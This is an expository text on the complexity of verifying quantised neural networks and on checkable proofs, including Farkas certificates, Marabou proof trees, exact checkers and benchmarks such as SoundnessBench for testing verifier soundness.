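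Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, show that verifying quantised networks against linear specifications remains NP-complete. The problem is NP-hard because the 3SAT reduction needs only simple numbers such as 0, ½ and 1, which the usual formats represent exactly. Membership in NP is easier to prove than for real numbers because an input to an already quantised network has a limited number of bits, so it can be the certificate.

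The complexity can rise if the specification uses *bit-vector logic*, which applies "and", "or" and "not" to individual bits. For example, the condition "the last bit is 0" allows the integers 2 and 4 but not 3. A conjunction of linear inequalities cannot express this, just as it could not exclude the value ½ in the 3SAT reduction.

| Network and number format | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
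|---|---|---|
| already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| rational weights, separate fixed-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| rational weights, separate floating-point format with constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| rational weights, any separate floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXP |

**PSPACE** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes NP and the whole polynomial hierarchy, and most complexity theorists believe it is larger than both.

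In the lower three rows, the query states the number of bits as a binary number, so a solution can be exponentially longer than the query. Alsmann and colleagues argue that a satisfiable query with linear specifications still has a short solution, as linear programs do. A bit-vector formula, however, can constrain every bit of a very long number.

On its own, such a formula only compares bits in the same position, and its satisfiability is in NP. The network links different positions, because doubling a number moves each bit one place to the left and addition carries from one place to the next. Together, the formula and network can therefore describe a very long computation, with one step per bit position. Alsmann and colleagues solve the problem in PSPACE by reading all the numbers one bit position at a time and storing only the position, the carries, the rounding information and the activation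 pattern.

The same method fails for general floating-point formats. Adding two numbers with very different exponents means shifting one of them by a huge number of places, and the algorithm would have to store all the bits in between. The exact complexity of this case is open.

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, who first proved PSPACE-hardness, concluded in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) that the extra difficulty comes from the quantised network, since the bit-vector formula alone is in NP. Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to the specification language, since linear specifications keep the problem in NP. The table supports a combination of causes, because the complexity rises only when a bit-vector specification is combined with a network whose number of bits is a separate binary input. For a network already stored with 8 or 32 bits per number,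 exact verification stays in NP.

Quantised networks are harder to verify in practice, even though they belong to the same class. Rounding turns ReLU into a step function, and the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of bits. Henzinger and colleagues note that this makes methods based on linear programming extremely inefficient. They used bit-level solvers instead and made them up to a thousand times faster.

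### A certificate for one case

If a verifier answers "violated", running the network on the supposed counterexample will show whether the answer is wrong, but checking a "holds" answer requires a proof. When a linear program has no solution, *Farkas' lemma* guarantees a simple proof, in which one multiplies the inequalities by non-negative numbers and adds them to get the contradiction "0 ≤ c" for some negative number c.

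Consider the query y ≥ 2.5 on the two-input network in the case where both neurons are active. The relevant constraints are y = 2x₁, x₁ ≤ 1 and y ≥ 2.5. With all variables on the left, the proof is

1 · ( y − 2x₁ ≤ 0 )

2 · ( x₁ ≤ 1 )

1 · ( −y ≤ −2.5 )

The variables cancel, and the sum is 0 ≤ −0.5. Any solution would have to satisfy this impossible inequality, so none exists.

The certificate consists of the multipliers 1, 2 and 1. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) requires such multipliers to be rational, so that a checker can compute the sum exactly. Finding the multipliers takes a linear-programming solver, but the checker only multiplies and adds. The solver can use rounded arithmetic, as long as the multipliers it returns pass the exact check.

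### Proofs for a whole search tree

Marabou's proofs have the same shape as its search tree. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes how Marabou builds this *proof tree* during the search, with a Farkas certificate at each leaf. For y ≥ 2.5, a tree that splits first on z₁ and then on z₂ needs three certificates:

| Leaf | Constraints used | Their sum |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ ≤ 0 | y = a₁ + a₂, a₁ ≤ 0, a₂ ≤ 2, y ≥ 2.5 | 0 ≤ −0.5 |
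| z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≤ 0 | y = x₁ + x₂, x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≤ 1, y ≥ 2.5 | 0 ≤ −0.5 |
| z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≥ 0 | y = 2x₁, x₁ ≤ 1, y ≥ 2.5 | 0 ≤ −0.5 |

The bound a₂ ≤ 2 in the top row needs its own proof because it is not part of the query. Adding the bounds on x₁ and x₂ gives z₂ ≤ 2, and a rule for ReLU then gives a₂ ≤ 2. Marabou records such a step as a *lemma* containing the starting bound, the new bound and the multipliers that justify it. The checker must confirm that the splits cover every case, that each lemma follows and that each leaf ends in a contradiction.

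Marabou stores multipliers only for the equations, and the checker tests whether the combined equation contradicts the variable bounds. PICID learns its clauses from the same contradictions. Isac and colleagues convert these proofs into Alethe, an SMT proof format that also requires the multipliers of the bounds, and prove that the conversion is always possible. An Alethe checker can then test Marabou's reasoning without using Marabou's code.

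The main difficulty with checkable proofs is their size. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the proof depends heavily on the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons, and that storing it can take a lot of memory even for small networks. Reluplex's proofs of property 1 for the ACAS Xu networks took about 1.5 million splits. If every leaf stored one eight-byte multiplier for each of the 300 ReLUs, the certificates would take up about 3.6 gigabytes, excluding lemmas. The checker also has to visit every leaf, although each check is quick.

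The checker can have errors of its own. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's built-in checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic. If the exact sum at some leaf is 0 ≤ 0, which is not a contradiction, a rounding error could turn it into 0 ≤ −10⁻¹⁷, and the checker would accept a false proof.

A formally verified checker with exact arithmetic avoids this. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes the first such checker for neural network verification. It combines Farkas' lemma with the tree structure of Marabou's proofs. Verifying Marabou itself would be nearly infeasible, because it is a large library optimised for speed. The checker is much smaller, and if it accepts a proof, the result holds even if Marabou's search contained errors.

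These proofs eliminate mistakes in the verifier's arithmetic and code, but they still concern the real-valued network, which differs from the deployed one. They also require the verifier to record its reasoning in a checkable form, which most tools don't do.

### Testing verifiers on known counterexamples

When verifiers don't produce proofs, developers usually compare the answers of several tools. This fails when one tool reports "holds" and no other tool can find a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported that every property in a benchmark of image networks held, and no participant could refute any of them. The answers later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou used.

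In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) recount this case and propose a benchmark with known counterexamples. They trained 26 networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting ordinary attacks, which left 206 hidden counterexamples. The networks include several architectures and use ReLU, sigmoid or tanh. A verifier that returns "holds" for a property with a known counterexample is wrong, and Zhou and colleagues used this test to find bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

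About half of the examples they started from have no planted counterexample, so developers can't assume every property is false. Kaulen and colleagues report, however, that all properties in the 2025 competition version had counterexamples and that this was disclosed in the published description. SAT ReLU tests both kinds of error, since it contains 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas. Passing either benchmark doesn't prove a verifier sound, because a bug may affect only other networks.

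Even a known counterexample can be ambiguous if it is close to the boundary. Earlier competitions allowed counterexamples to violate the constraints by a small tolerance. On the two-input network, the query y > 2 has no solution in the permitted square, but the input (1.0001, 0), just outside it, gives y = 2.0002. With an input tolerance of 0.0001, both "holds" and "violated" would have counted as correct.

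Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition, where a wrong answer loses 150 points, removed the tolerance on inputs. The organisers run each submitted input through one fixed version of a standard program. If the output misses the query's constraints by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't be used to penalise another tool that answered "holds". Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the scoring reproducible but doesn't settle the borderline cases, because the standard program also rounds.
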